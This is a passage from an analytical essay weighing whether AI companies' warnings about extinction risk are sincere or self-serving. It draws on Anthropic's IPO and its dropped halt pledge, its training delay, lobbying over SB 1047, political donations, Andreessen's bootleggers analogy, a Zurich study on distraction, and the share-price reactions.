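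Anthropic did promote AI's power to investors. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors that without this it would lose to its rivals. Amodei wants the law to limit the same process. Investors were paying for the expected gains from self-improvement, and the danger was one of the drawbacks.

Anthropic listed its views on AI safety as a risk in its IPO filing, warning that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the public good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less.

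### When caution is expensive

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Of all the company's decisions, this one most undermines the view that its warnings are sincere. According to Nolan, the new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts. That standard is weak if the rivals are careless, and Anthropic says their carelessness is why it needs to compete with them.

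Anthropic dropped its promise to stop as the race became more intense. A company that sincerely feared its rivals might make the same choice, but a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up substantial business for a principle, though this principle had little to do with extinction.

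On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers couldn't use them again until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the resulting system as licensing in practice. Anthropic had no choice, so the withdrawal wasn't a sacrifice for safety, but it shows why describing your own product as dangerous is a risky way to sell it. Anthropic kept issuing warnings afterwards, including Amodei's two essays on slowing down.

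On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, or longer if its security and alignment work weren't ready by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as security and alignment. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a shorter wait of 14 days.

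The delay came eleven days after the share sale, when the money had already been raised. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also doubted the value of the outside evaluators Amodei had promised to admit. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but supervisors have state authority to punish a bank that ignores them.

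In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

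On the danger of runaway AI, the companies have accepted short delays, such as Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's two-week halt in August, and have endorsed larger sacrifices that their competitors would share. None has accepted a long and expensive halt alone. Companies that cared only about publicity would behave this way, but so would frightened companies that did not trust their competitors to leave the race. This part of the record therefore does little to show which explanation is right, although it does show that nobody should rely on the companies to stop voluntarily.

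### Whom the laws would burden

Lobbying is a better test than essays because it shows what companies want when a law might pass. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous".

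A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft it, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say it was written in an alarmist style about existential risk. It would have required safety tests and made developers liable for some catastrophes, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman and the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September.

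Most of the companies fought a strict law inspired by fear of AI when it was close to passing, which counts against the theory that they spread that fear to obtain strict laws. Their behaviour better fits Kayser-Bril's theory that they use fear to obtain weak or voluntary rules. It also suggests that not everyone who signed the statement was willing to give something up because of it.

Political donations are similarly divided. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These are early figures, not totals for the 2026 elections. Still, if the industry had a common plan to frighten lawmakers into regulating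 it, its leading companies and their executives wouldn't be funding both sides.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, an accusation the company rejects. Whether a safety law favours large companies depends mostly on which companies it covers. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion but 5 percent for one that takes in $100 million, so a law that treats both the same helps the larger one.

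American lawmakers have mostly avoided this by exempting smaller companies. California passed a weaker law in 2025, with Anthropic's support, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The June order applied to one of the largest companies. So far there is little sign that AI safety rules have protected the leading companies from small competitors, but a licensing system could if regulators were slow or favored companies they already knew.

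The risk is greater in some of the bills now before Congress. In early December 2026 the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Large companies could afford the lawyers and withstand the delay. But according to The Straits Times, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. The companies spending the most on development would lose the most from a suspension.

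Amodei's own proposals include some that could hurt Anthropic and some that could help it. Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing any broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, and a company looking for easy protection would have taken the opposite side. But Amodei also supports three bills intended to hold back China, and these would burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not Anthropic.

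### People who gain by dismissing the danger

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2023 essay that AI won't kill anyone by its own choice. He compared the people who say it might to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because they could sell illegal alcohol at high prices. In Andreessen's comparison, the sincere campaigners are the Baptists and the heads of AI companies are the bootleggers.

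The analogy explains well how honest and self-interested people can support the same law, but it leaves out the brewers, who sold alcohol legally and stood to lose their businesses. Andreessen is in much the same position as the brewers, because his firm invests in AI companies and pays for campaigns against strict AI laws. Bareis and colleagues count him among the people who have moved the existential risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking, even though he has spent years arguing against it.

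Jensen Huang was running Nvidia when he dismissed the danger, so he had money at stake too. So does LeCun, who left Meta and founded a start-up working on an alternative to language models. He gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end, but he held that view long before he founded the company. Scott Alexander makes the same defence of the heads of AI companies, pointing out that their fears are older than their companies. Anyone who accepts this defence for one side should accept it for the other.

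### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender fear that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this and published the results in 2025 as "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms".

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

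Headlines about AI catastrophe made study participants more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about AI's present harms. They were much more concerned about those harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can tell a survey that they are very worried about both discrimination and extinction, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The participants also read a few headlines once, while critics are concerned about years of coverage. An experiment in which people divide a fixed budget between present and future risks, or a study of how lawmakers spend their time, would come closer to testing whether attention to one risk reduces action on the other.

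The warnings might distract experts from AI's present harms even if they don't distract the public. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of large technology companies, the infrastructure AI needs or the politics around it. They want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcomes to how people and institutions use AI now. But they had selected papers that were mainly about existential risk, so the scarcity of other subjects isn't surprising. To show that the warnings distract experts, they would have needed evidence that the papers on extinction slowed the growth of research on present harms.

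### Investors and the public

If warnings are good advertising for shares, investors should respond to them. The best-known example is Anthropic's announcement on November 30 that it would delay training. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. For a company worth roughly $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of about $90 billion.

Investors may have liked the delay for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. Before the listing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that AI accidents could cost shareholders money through lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers, and that safety was central to Anthropic's brand. Investors could have seen a six-week delay as a small sacrifice to reduce those risks. Rumours also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company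 didn't confirm them and some experts doubted them, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares for that reason.

A single opening price is also weak evidence because new shares move a lot. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the price rose above $111 on the first day of trading and then settled at around $97, a fall of about 13 percent with no warning to explain it. A proper test would compare AI companies' shares with the rest of the market on many days when somebody gave a prominent warning.

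Anthropic's share sale doesn't clearly show whether the warnings helped the company either. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares finished their first day 17 percent above the offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The warnings clearly hadn't frightened investors away. But the company's value of $1.3 trillion, though about a third higher than in May, was about a third lower than the $2 trillion that some had expected. The rise since May might suggest that the September warnings helped, and the shortfall that they hurt, but revenue, competition and the general mood about AI changed over the same months, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings.

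There is no good evidence yet on whether those warnings made people trust AI companies more or less. Coxon's posts got 170 million views, but some viewers may have thought he was exaggerating. Tangermann notes that politicians who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress, which gives little reason to think voters have come to see the companies as their protectors. But opposition to data centres was already growing before September, and people have other reasons for it, such as the price of electricity.
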